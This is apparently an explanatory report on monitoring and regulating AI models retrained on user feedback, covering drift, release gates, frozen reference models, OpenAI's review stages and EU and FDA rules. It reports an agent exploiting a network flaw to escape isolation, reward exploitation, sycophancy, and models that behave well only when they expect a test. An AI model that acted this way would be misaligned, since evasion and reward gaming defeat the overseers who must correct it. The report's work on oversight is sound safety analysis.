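Rolling back to an earlier version is the quickest way to stop a harmful loop, but it restores only the model. It can't undo what people did on the model's bad advice, or remove the model's text from other companies' training data. Someone also has to notice the problem first, and release test results can hide it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses software that tries several updates each round and keeps the one with the highest test score if it beats the current model's. Because scores are noisy, the chosen update may have scored highest by chance.

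Suppose every proposed update is really half a point worse than the current model, but in 40% of rounds one of them looks better and the software accepts it. The model then loses 0.2 points a round on average, which adds up to 20 points after 100 rounds, or three weeks at Composer's pace, even though every accepted update looked like an improvement. This calculation assumes new test questions each round. If the questions are reused, the software may accept fewer updates, because each one has to beat a score that was itself partly luck.

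Competition between models also helps. Qiu and colleagues' equations for human-AI lock-in include only one AI, but a real user who doubts one chatbot can ask another. This works less well if the rivals learn from the same web pages and the same kind of user approval, since they may share the same mistakes. Competition also favors whatever people reward. In the theoretical model of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a family of AI models dies out if people stop rewarding the behavior its copies share. This would eliminate models that annoy their users while leaving flattering ones in use.

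The threat of losing users gives companies a strong reason to fix obvious faults. But users who leave stop contributing to the training data. If the people who dislike a flattering chatbot cancel their subscriptions, the next model is trained mainly on the reactions of those who enjoy the flattery. The users who depend on the chatbot most are probably also the least likely to leave.

Fresh data from outside the loop, which kept the loop stable in the watch-time example, can also correct errors that users have stopped noticing. Laboratory measurements and fact-checking can correct false factual beliefs, although Qiu and colleagues say that how such influences interact with the loop is an open question. There is no equivalent measurement for moral and political values, so a drift in values would be harder to correct.

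People change their habits slowly, which limits how fast even frequent retraining can affect society and leaves time to investigate and respond. But slow change is also harder to detect. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people can't reliably detect a shift in belief of one percentage point from one year to the next, though a shift of that size every year would add up to 20 points over two decades.

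## How can a retraining loop be monitored?

A company can undo a bad update only after someone notices it, and slow changes are easy to miss. People can look for problems in the data before training, in users' behaviour, and in the model before and after release. Each check misses some problems, so a company needs several.

### Checking the lessons before training

Engineers can catch problems earliest by checking training examples before a model learns from them. A provenance record for each example can list where the example came from, which checkpoint wrote or influenced it, what the user changed, and which rule admitted it to the training set. These records are most useful after a rollback. If engineers restore an earlier model but keep training on reactions to the faulty one, the next update may bring the fault back. The records let them find those reactions and exclude them from training.

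A company can also track how much of its new data came from AI. When a student pastes in an essay that the company's chatbot wrote last month, software can find the essay in the logs and label it. If the AI-written share keeps rising, each round of retraining is adding less fresh information. But the search misses text that was heavily reworded or came from rival chatbots. It also can't identify people who have picked up a chatbot's phrases, since they wrote every word themselves.

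For text of unknown origin, *SynthSentry* offers a statistical test. It measures a batch of documents in three ways: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly word sequences go from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. AI-written text tends to contain fewer rare sequences and to produce less disagreement. Software then calculates how far the batch is from ordinary human writing:

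$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Here $f$ holds the batch's three measurements, $\mu$ holds their averages in text from before chatbots were common, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each measurement normally varies and how they vary together.

Some human writing is naturally repetitive, so a badly chosen threshold causes false alarms. When the threshold was based on the same 15 documents used to set $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, it wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic samples, against a target of 5%. A threshold based on 100 separate documents flagged 4–7% of clean samples in every field tested. Most of the supposedly human text came from templates, though, so the rates for real contracts or medical notes could differ.

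Other results also give reason for caution. Vocabulary alone tracked the share of synthetic text slightly better than the full score did (correlations of 0.97 and 0.93), because the synthetic text in that test was crudely repetitive. Running the three language models on a billion tokens would take five to ten months on one processor core, although using them only for borderline batches would cut the time by about 62%. In a small training experiment, the synthetic text did no measurable harm, so removing it brought no benefit. Removing three quarters of the data also deleted some real facts, and the trained model did worse. None of the tests used text from a frontier model or from repeated rounds of retraining. For now, the score looks more useful for detecting changes in the data from month to month than for deciding which documents to delete.

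People also need to read some of the lessons. The number depends on how rare the problem is, not on how many users the system has. If a share $p$ of lessons is bad, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 300 lessons has a 95% chance of including at least one with a problem that affects 1% of lessons. Rarer problems require much larger samples. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting reality in 0.076% of Claude conversations. A reviewer would have to read about 3,900 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one.

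Reviewers can find more faults by also checking lessons that look unusual, such as those with the highest rewards or groups of ratings that support the same odd claim. Some faults don't show in the text. In Kongsilp's customer-service simulation, a customer warmly thanked an agent that had failed to cancel their flights. A reviewer could discover the failure only by checking the airline's database.

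### Measuring the effect on people

Analysts can separate what people wanted from what the system led them to choose only if the log pairs each suggestion with the person's response. The log should also record which checkpoint made the suggestion, what else the system could have offered, and how likely it was to offer each option. Analysts can then give more weight to reactions to items the system rarely showed, as in the correction for police patrols, but this can't help with items it never showed.

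A log records only what people do inside the product. To find out whether their opinions or habits are changing, a company can set up a holdout group, a random set of users who keep an old model while everyone else gets the updates. Differences between the groups show what the updates did. Measuring the effect of having a chatbot at all requires a group without one, which is easier to arrange before launch because people who lose a chatbot they already use may switch to a rival.

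Each of these groups needs roughly 39,000 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point shift in a belief that about half of people hold. That is far more than in an ordinary opinion poll, but a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users.

Holdouts tend to underestimate influence that spreads between people. Someone on the old model still reads emails and articles that others wrote with the new one, so if the new model changes how everybody writes, both groups change together. Assigning whole schools or workplaces to one version would capture more of this effect.

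The old model also becomes outdated, and its users may differ from everyone else only because their chatbot lacks information about recent events. Engineers also have to patch the old model, because it would be wrong to leave its users with known security holes or dangerous answers, and the patches make it a slightly less exact reference. Starting a new holdout group about every six months would limit both problems but make it harder to measure effects that take years to appear.

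### Why compare with a frozen model?

A release gate usually compares a new checkpoint with the one in service. Suppose that each round costs the model 0.5% of its ability at some task, and that the gate tolerates losses of up to 1% because test scores are noisy. Every checkpoint passes, but after 100 rounds the remaining ability is

$$0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$$

or 61% of the original.

Comparing each new checkpoint with a frozen reference model makes the loss visible, because the gap between them keeps growing. If the original model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, the first round lowers the score by 0.4 points, well within the test's margin of error of about 2.5 points. After 20 rounds the score is about 72.4%, a drop that chance can no longer plausibly explain.

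The comparison is fair only if both models answer the same questions and the same grader marks their answers. If the grader is itself a model, engineers need to freeze it too. Otherwise a grader that has become more lenient could hide the decline.

Comparing a retrained model with a frozen one can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Software can count how often each model uses every word and phrase, then list the biggest increases. ChatGPT's goblins would probably have appeared on this list before anyone suspected them, but a change of tone might not show up in word counts.

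The frozen model may have been sycophantic from the start, and many of the retrained model's differences from it will be improvements, so people still have to judge which changes they want.

### Variety and rare cases

A rising success rate can hide a loss of variety, as it did when Ng and Dodgson's file-cleaning agent completed more tasks with far fewer scripts. Engineers can check for this by giving the new model and the frozen one the same prompts many times and counting the meaningfully different answers. Unusual dialects, diseases or programming languages need their own tests, because they barely affect the average score.

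Even a separate count for each category can mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained a small generator of clothing pictures. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, so a monitor that counted only bags would have shown no problem, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The experiment added random disturbances to the generated pictures before reusing them, which caused the classifier to label other items as bags and made the real bags less typical.

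Their method forecasts such losses mostly from single rounds of training, so engineers don't have to run the whole loop at every setting:

1. Run a few short loops and save what the models produce.
2. Build many training sets from this material, with different numbers of rare examples, and train a new model on each for one round.
3. Measure how often each new model produces the rare case.
4. Calculate how the number of rare examples is likely to change from round to round.

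If the model responds in the same way every round, the risk after six rounds is

$$R = \mu P^6 h$$

Here $\mu$ lists the probability of starting with each number of rare examples, $P$ gives the probability of moving from one number to another in one round, and $h$ gives, for each number, the probability that a model trained on that many rare examples has lost the rare case. In these tests, "lost" meant that the model produced the rare case less than half as often as it occurred in the original data.

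In one setting, the method predicted a 25.6% risk of losing the rare case, and 26.4% of real six-round loops lost it. The average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of small model. It was 16.4 points for the tenth, an image-generation method called DDIM, because the model kept drifting in a way that couldn't be seen in single rounds. Zhang and colleagues could detect this drift by running some loops for several rounds and checking whether typical examples kept disappearing.

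Most of these models generated points on a plane, and each round used only 128 training examples. A chatbot has far more kinds of rare case, and someone has to name a case before the method can forecast its loss. The method is a promising experiment for developers to try, but they can't yet rely on it as a test.

### Behaviour and reward

To test for sycophancy, testers can ask a model the same factual question with and without a user's wrong guess, and measure how much the guess changes the answer. OpenAI didn't require a sycophancy test before the flattering GPT-4o update. Testers should also vary the user's apparent background, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful encouragement only to the few users who rewarded it. For agents that keep notes, the test should include realistic notes, since Shao and colleagues found that memory alone could make an agent much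 less likely to refuse malicious requests.

Behavioural gates are weaker when models suspect a test, because a model may behave well only while it expects to be graded.

Engineers can plot the reward in each round beside a measure of success that training doesn't use. They might check whether a booking exists in the airline's system, whether code passes hidden tests, or how experts rate a sample of answers. If the reward keeps rising while the independent measure falls, the model is probably exploiting the reward. If the independent measure stays flat, it may have reached its maximum, so someone needs to look at examples.

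An independent measure becomes less independent once engineers use it to choose between checkpoints, so it helps to reserve one set of questions only for occasional audits.

### How often may a gate be wrong?

Composer's pace of one version every five hours would mean 144 releases a month. If each release has a 1% chance of getting a harmful model past the gate, the chance of at least one in a month is

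$$1 - 0.99^{144} \approx 0.76$$

or about 76%. This treats the releases as independent. Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so harmful ones would probably come in clusters, with more months free of trouble and several bad releases in the others.

An error budget sets the total risk that the company will accept and uses it to calculate how much each release may contribute. To keep the monthly risk of a harmful release at 5%, the chance that any one release is harmful has to be about 1 in 2,800. Demonstrating this from the gate's own record would take about 8,400 releases without a harmful one, or nearly five years.

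A faster way is to make faulty checkpoints on purpose and count how many the gate stops. If 2% of new checkpoints are harmful, the gate must miss no more than 1 in 56 of them, and it would have to stop about 170 planted faults in a row to show this with 95% confidence. Planted faults only cover failures that engineers can imagine, so the test still somewhat overstates how well the gate works.

The overall false-alarm rate also needs a limit. If a gate runs 20 independent tests and each wrongly rejects 5% of good checkpoints, the gate will stop 64% of good checkpoints, and staff will probably start overriding it. If each test wrongly rejects only 1%, the gate will stop 18%.

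### Choosing when to update

Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, turn such a budget into a release schedule. They call an update unsafe if it lowers average performance, and limit the expected number of unsafe updates over a period to $\varepsilon$. From records of past training runs, they estimate two quantities for each pair of dates $i$ and $j$. $R_{ij}$ is the value of keeping the model from date $i$ in service until date $j$, and $S_{ij}$ is the chance that the model replacing it on date $j$ is worse. Software then finds the series of release dates that solves

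$$\max \sum R_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum S_{ij} \le \varepsilon$$

Waiting makes each update safer because steady improvement adds up faster than random variation. In their mathematical analysis, if training improves a model by $\mu$ a day on average, with random variation of size $\sigma$, then the chance that a model trained $h$ days later is worse than the current one is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu\sqrt{h}}{\sigma}\right)$$

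where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. Suppose that $\mu$ is half of $\sigma$ and there is no other gate. With daily releases, 31% of updates make the model worse, or about 113 a year. With weekly releases the figure is 9%, or about five a year. With a release every 30 days it is 0.3%, or about one in 27 years.

The same example shows what a stricter budget costs.

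| Unsafe updates allowed | Days between releases |
|---|---|
| One a year | About 13 |
| One in 10 years | About 24 |
| One in 100 years | About 38 |

Making the budget ten times stricter lengthens the wait by at most about two weeks. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in general, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the strictness.

They tested the method on simulated treatment decisions and on data from a large trial of stroke treatments. In the simulation where improvement was clearest, with a budget of 0.01 unsafe updates, their schedule kept 82% of the benefit of updating at every opportunity, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval. Their schedule did better partly because it placed most updates early, when the model was improving fastest.

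Two assumptions limit the method's use in a feedback loop. The first is that the released model does not affect the data that later models train on, but a chatbot retrained on its users' reactions does. The second is that new models are better on average than old ones, so the method would not help with a loop that loses 0.5% every round. The method also counts a trivial loss of accuracy and a serious new danger as one unsafe update each. It is a good guide to how often to release a model that is generally improving, but a company would still need the comparison with a frozen model to know whether its model is improving.

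### Staged release and rollback

A company can release a new model to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. A fault that appears quickly then affects fewer people, but a slower one may not appear until everyone has the model. The GPT-4o update reached everyone before OpenAI recognised the problem. A company that updates its model daily can keep each version in the early stages for several days while it trains newer ones. Users still get an update every day, but it is a few days old.

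A company should keep several older checkpoints for rollback, because if a habit has spread through several versions, as the goblins did, the previous version has it too. When the company rolls back, it also has to restore or clean any memories that the faulty model wrote. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, recommends version control so that engineers can trace what changed and how the automated tests went. If no earlier version is safe, engineers can filter the system's inputs and outputs or take it offline.

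Frequent small updates are quick, but they can build up biases and overwrite old skills (catastrophic forgetting). The chapter describes a common compromise, which is to also rebuild the model from old and new data every month or year. A rebuild could also serve as a test. If the rebuilt model behaves very differently from one that reached the same date through 30 small updates, the order of the updates or their accumulated errors have changed the result.

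Rate limits can slow harmful change even when nobody has identified its cause. Engineers can cap how far one update moves the model, how many lessons one account contributes, and how far the model may move from the frozen reference before a person reviews it. Under the last cap, a hundred small updates in the same direction trigger the same review as one large update.

### OpenAI's review stages

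OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company moves its most capable models from training to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account, lists the main protections.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
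| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers (software that flags dangerous requests and actions) and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. In one test, the company replays records of work with Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model tends to act. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and looks again at the alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

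OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would require a check during training as well as at the end, which could help with faults that build up over a long run.

Using a model at work for weeks can expose faults that a fixed test misses, but OpenAI's staff aren't typical users. They are less likely than the public to ask a chatbot to confirm a delusion. The stages also suit new models better than daily updates. A company that retrained a chatbot every day would need a rule for how much the chatbot could change before it had to go through all the stages again.

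### Can human reviewers keep up?

On 20 September, an agent training on a search task at OpenAI found a flaw in its network's settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

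This incident was an escape from isolation, not a case of learning bad behavior from users, but the timing is relevant to retraining. Most of the delay came after a person had started looking. A chatbot with daily updates could tolerate a delay of two and a half hours, but Sona would release 15 new versions in that time. In a loop that fast, software has to stop updates as soon as a limit is crossed, and people can then decide whether to restart them.

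Reading samples is manageable when updates are less frequent. At three minutes each, 300 lessons take 15 hours, or a day's work for about two reviewers, whether the chatbot has a million users or a billion. Reading 3,900 lessons in a day would take about 25 reviewers, and reading that many for every five-hour update would take about 120.

Keeping reviewers attentive is harder than keeping enough of them on staff. A reviewer who has approved 100 good checkpoints in a row will expect the next one to be good too. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant extra work, so a reviewer who has to write a long justification for each rejection will probably reject too few checkpoints. Managers can plant faults in the work and measure how many of them the reviewers catch.

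AI monitors can read far more than people can. OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Monitors from the same family as the model may share its blind spots, so it makes sense for people to check a sample of what the monitors pass.

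Delaying an update does more harm in some cases than in others. At the rate in *X-split Argus*, a three-day delay would reduce a recommender's advantage by about 0.15 percentage points. In the cryptocurrency study, a gate that rejected most new models produced better forecasts than releasing them all. Delay does the most harm when the current model is dangerous and the update would fix it. Companies therefore need a quick route for rollbacks and narrow repairs that doesn't let ordinary updates skip their checks.

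### A plan for a chatbot updated daily

Imagine a chatbot with 10 million users that trains each night on 20,000 of their conversations. The numbers below are illustrative, and a medical chatbot would need stricter ones.

| When | Check | What triggers human review |
|---|---|---|
| Every night, before training | Reviewers read 300 random lessons and 100 that software marks as unusual | Any dangerous lesson, or more than three wrong ones in the random sample |
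| Every morning | The new model and the frozen launch model answer the same 2,000 questions, plus separate sets on rare topics | A score 3 points below the launch model's, or a clear loss on any rare topic |
| Every morning | Software compares sycophancy, refusals, variety and wording in 2,000 answers from each model | A difference of more than three times the sampling error, two mornings in a row |
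| During release | 1% of users get the model for a day, then 10% for two days, then everyone | A jump in complaints, or in reports of harm |
| Every week | Experts rate 200 answers without knowing which model wrote them | Reward has risen while the experts' ratings have fallen |
| Every month | Engineers plant faulty checkpoints and rebuild the model from all approved data | The gate misses a fault, or the rebuilt model behaves differently |
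| Every six months | A survey compares users of the launch model with everyone else | A shift of more than one point in beliefs, or a rise in dependence |

Each night's reading takes about 20 hours in total, so three reviewers can do it. If only a third of people answer the survey, about 120,000 users (1.2% of the total) have to stay on the launch model. Whenever a check triggers a review, the current model stays in service until a named person approves a release. A missed message or a public holiday then delays an update instead of letting a bad one through. Complaints about the current model, or reports that it has caused harm, go straight to someone who can roll it back.

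The flattering opening line from earlier can be used to test the plan. It starts in 1% of answers, and each daily update raises its odds by 10%. On the ninth morning, about 47 of the new model's 2,000 answers contain it, compared with about 20 of the launch model's. The difference is more than three times the sampling error. It is that large again on the tenth morning, and the release stops. Because of the three-day delay, most users still have a version that uses the line in just under 2% of answers.

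A comparison with the previous day's model would have shown 47 flattering answers against 42, which could easily be chance. Reviewers would have seen about seven flattering openings instead of three among their 300 random lessons, and probably wouldn't have been concerned. Once the release stops, someone has to decide whether the flattery is a fault. They can't rely on the ratings for that, because users kept the flattering answers more often than the others.

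## What does the law require of systems that keep learning?

Product-safety law mostly assumes that a product is finished when it goes on sale. A manufacturer tests a lift or a pacemaker, shows that it meets the rules, and must repeat the process only after a major change. Applied literally, this rule could make every retrained model a new product. The European Union and the United States have adopted similar solutions, in which a company describes its future changes in advance and an update that stays within the description needs no new assessment.

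Most of the requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must design these systems to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs affect the data the system later takes in, and must take suitable measures against any such loop that remains. One example is a bank whose model learns only from the loans it granted. The bank could reweight its data or lend to a few applicants it would normally reject, but the article doesn't prescribe a method or set a limit on the remaining bias.

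This part of Article 15(4) covers only feedback loops that involve biased outputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses "feedback loop" more broadly, for any cycle in which a model's outputs change its later inputs. In the watch-time example, the platform's promotion of a video doubled its viewing time and the predictions were perfectly accurate, so it is debatable whether anything was biased.

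It is also unclear which systems "continue to learn". *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes such learning as a system "automatically adapting" how it works. This description fits a model that software updates every night. It fits less well when engineers retrain a model by hand each quarter, although the same bias can return through the data.

### When does an update create a new product?

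A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this means a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* adds an explicit exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider (usually the developer) determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

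Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that uses software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't cover them. Retraining the software on the latest twelve months of applications is much closer to maintenance, but it could still shift the results for some demographic groups. In that case, whether it counts as a substantial modification depends on what the original assessment allowed for.

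For hiring, credit and most other listed purposes, the provider carries out that assessment itself, without an outside body. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose how broadly to define its scope. A provider that lists many possible changes at the start will need fewer new assessments later, and no outsider has to approve the list beforehand.

An update that stays within its plan can also cause problems in other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor retrains its model on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

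Staged releases are also hard to classify under the Act. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Separate rules allow such tests for high-risk systems, with a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr notes that giving a new version to some users of an existing service could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. If a system like Cursor Tab were high-risk, this question would arise at every update, because its training loop needs users' reactions to each new version before it can train the next.

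### Monitoring and human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require anyone to review the training examples or approve a retrained version. A recruiter could have full power to reject a shortlist while software chose the training examples, retrained the model and released it. If the recruiter's decisions were also used as training labels, the next model would learn from any careless approvals.

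Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is a better fit for retraining. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Recital 155 calls this monitoring key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights. But a hiring model that becomes slightly less fair each month might eventually break equality law without any one event prompting a report.

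Users' complaints could help providers notice gradual changes, but Frik and colleagues found no official standards for designing feedback tools that people can find and understand and that give companies usable information.

### What applies now?

Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the central ones. The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to the readiness of technical standards. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates.

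| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Feedback loops (Article 15) and human oversight (Article 14) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | Not on the postponed list, but probably without practical effect until the high-risk classification applies |
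| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The same, with official guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027 |
| Use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias (Article 4a) | In force, as a permission |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year when the whole Act takes effect.

Article 4a is the one new provision in the table that companies can already use. Developers normally face strict limits on processing data such as health or ethnic origin, which makes it hard to check whether a model treats groups differently. The article lets them process such data under strict safeguards but doesn't oblige them to look for bias. For systems outside the high-risk class, it specifically mentions cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

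If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change to its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't settle whether new weights count as such a change. If they don't, a bank that launches a self-retraining credit model in November 2027 could keep replacing the model's weights for years without having to comply with Article 15(4).

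### Which systems fall outside the high-risk class?

Most of the fast loops in use today are not on the list. Music and video recommenders such as Sona and TikTok's are absent. Parliament proposed in 2023 to include the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and coding assistants such as Cursor's, are also not covered in their ordinary uses. Software that forecasts crime by district is probably not covered either, because the policing entries concern individual people. Matching like Lyft's may or may not be covered in Europe, since the list includes allocating work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, but not simply according to who is nearest.

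A general system can count as high-risk because of the purpose it is given. For example, a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it less clear how the law applies when staff in a personnel department use an ordinary chatbot to summarise and compare CVs. General chatbots also have no initial assessment that defines their purpose, so there is no baseline for judging whether an update is substantial.

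The high-risk rules, reproduced in law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, exempt some systems that only do preparatory work, but never a listed system that profiles people. On 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

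Other rules still apply to systems outside the class. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which could include harm from a feedback loop. Data-protection law also applies to any loop that trains on Europeans' personal data, whatever opt-out settings the company offers. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* explains that a person's right to erasure may require developers to reduce that person's influence on a trained model, which is technically difficult. The same law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a company can't store every conversation indefinitely in case it needs to investigate a bad update.

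### How the FDA approves changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before companies can sell them, and companies normally have to submit a new application to make a significant change. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

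Under the FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one.
- A protocol for making them. It covers how the manufacturer will collect and label data, retrain the model, measure its performance and deliver the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- An impact assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

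To make an update, the manufacturer follows the protocol, records the results and tells users what has changed. If the new version fails a test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires another application.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. The authorised version catches 92% of cases and clears 90% of healthy lungs. The plan allows retraining every three months on new X-rays from listed types of machine, labelled by two radiologists who can't see the software's output. Each new version must match both figures for men, women and each age group on 3,000 X-rays kept out of training.

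The next version scores 94% and 91% and passes for every group. The company can release it without a new application.

Now suppose the company saves money by replacing the radiologists' labels with a record of whether hospital doctors accepted the software's alerts. The new version also scores 94% and 91%, but the plan doesn't allow its release, because the company didn't train it the approved way. The company would have to apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and this one probably could. Doctors who trust the software may accept some false alerts, and the company would then train the next model on those mistakes as if they were correct. Using the software on children would also fall outside the plan, however well it performed.

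The guidance covers both automatic updates and those that people make. In principle, the FDA could approve a plan under which software retrains, tests and releases a model with no person approving each version, which is point 4 on the five-point scale of oversight. The FDA wouldn't permit point 5, because the manufacturer must still monitor the device and deal with problems. The manufacturer also has to convince reviewers that the protocol's automated tests are enough. This is easier for software that detects a collapsed lung, where experts can establish the right answer, than for a chatbot that comforts patients.

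### Can outsiders get the data?

Both systems rely heavily on information the company holds. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers request some of this information from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request it to study systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections, public health or children.

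Researchers have been able to apply for access to platforms' non-public data since 29 October 2025. They apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need the data they request. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Under the detailed rules, researchers may request data such as records of what individuals saw and did, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests.

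That is close to what Pedreschi and colleagues asked for. To measure a loop, a researcher would also need the date of each retraining and the model version that produced each recommendation. Researchers can't use the law to get records that a platform never kept. The law also doesn't let them run experiments. They couldn't make TikTok leave some users on an old model, but they could ask for the results if TikTok had already done so.

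The larger gap is in which services the rules cover. TikTok and YouTube are on the Commission's list of very large platforms, but Netflix, Yandex Music and Cursor are not. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it or a part of it, such as its web search. Platforms may also resist the rules. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

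Regulators have stronger powers than researchers. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI built into very large platforms, and it can order a company to keep data and give access to its systems. The first check on such AI is the platform's own risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. But according to the regulation's explanatory notes, officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without that consent, the AI Office might be unable to use an audit that revealed a harmful loop as evidence under the AI Act.

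### Do the rules block too much or too little?

Schnurr warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems, and recommends excluding routine updates. The project behind the paper had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules, though Schnurr states that the views are the author's own. Schnurr's concern is reasonable for repairs that nobody foresaw. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. A loop with a five-hour cycle would complete 432 rounds in that time. If the current version of a device is missing tumours, patients are harmed while the repair awaits approval.

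Advance plans remove much of this delay for predictable updates. They work less well for a model that learns from whatever its users do, because its developer can specify the training method and the tests but can't list what the model will learn.

The opposite worry is that many small changes, each too minor to need a new assessment, can add up to a large one, as with the hiring model that becomes slightly less fair each month. Whether the rules require a new assessment of the combined change depends largely on whether the provider's plan limits how far each version can differ from the previous one or from the version originally assessed, as with a frozen reference model.

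The FDA partly addresses this in its guidance by asking for the combined effect of all planned changes. Under the AI Act, planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but for most listed purposes the provider sets those limits and checks them itself. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments of whether a series of small updates has become substantial, but acknowledges the extra cost. The interval between reassessments would have to suit how often the model changes. A yearly reassessment would cover four versions of a model retrained each quarter, but 52,560 versions of one that changed every ten minutes.
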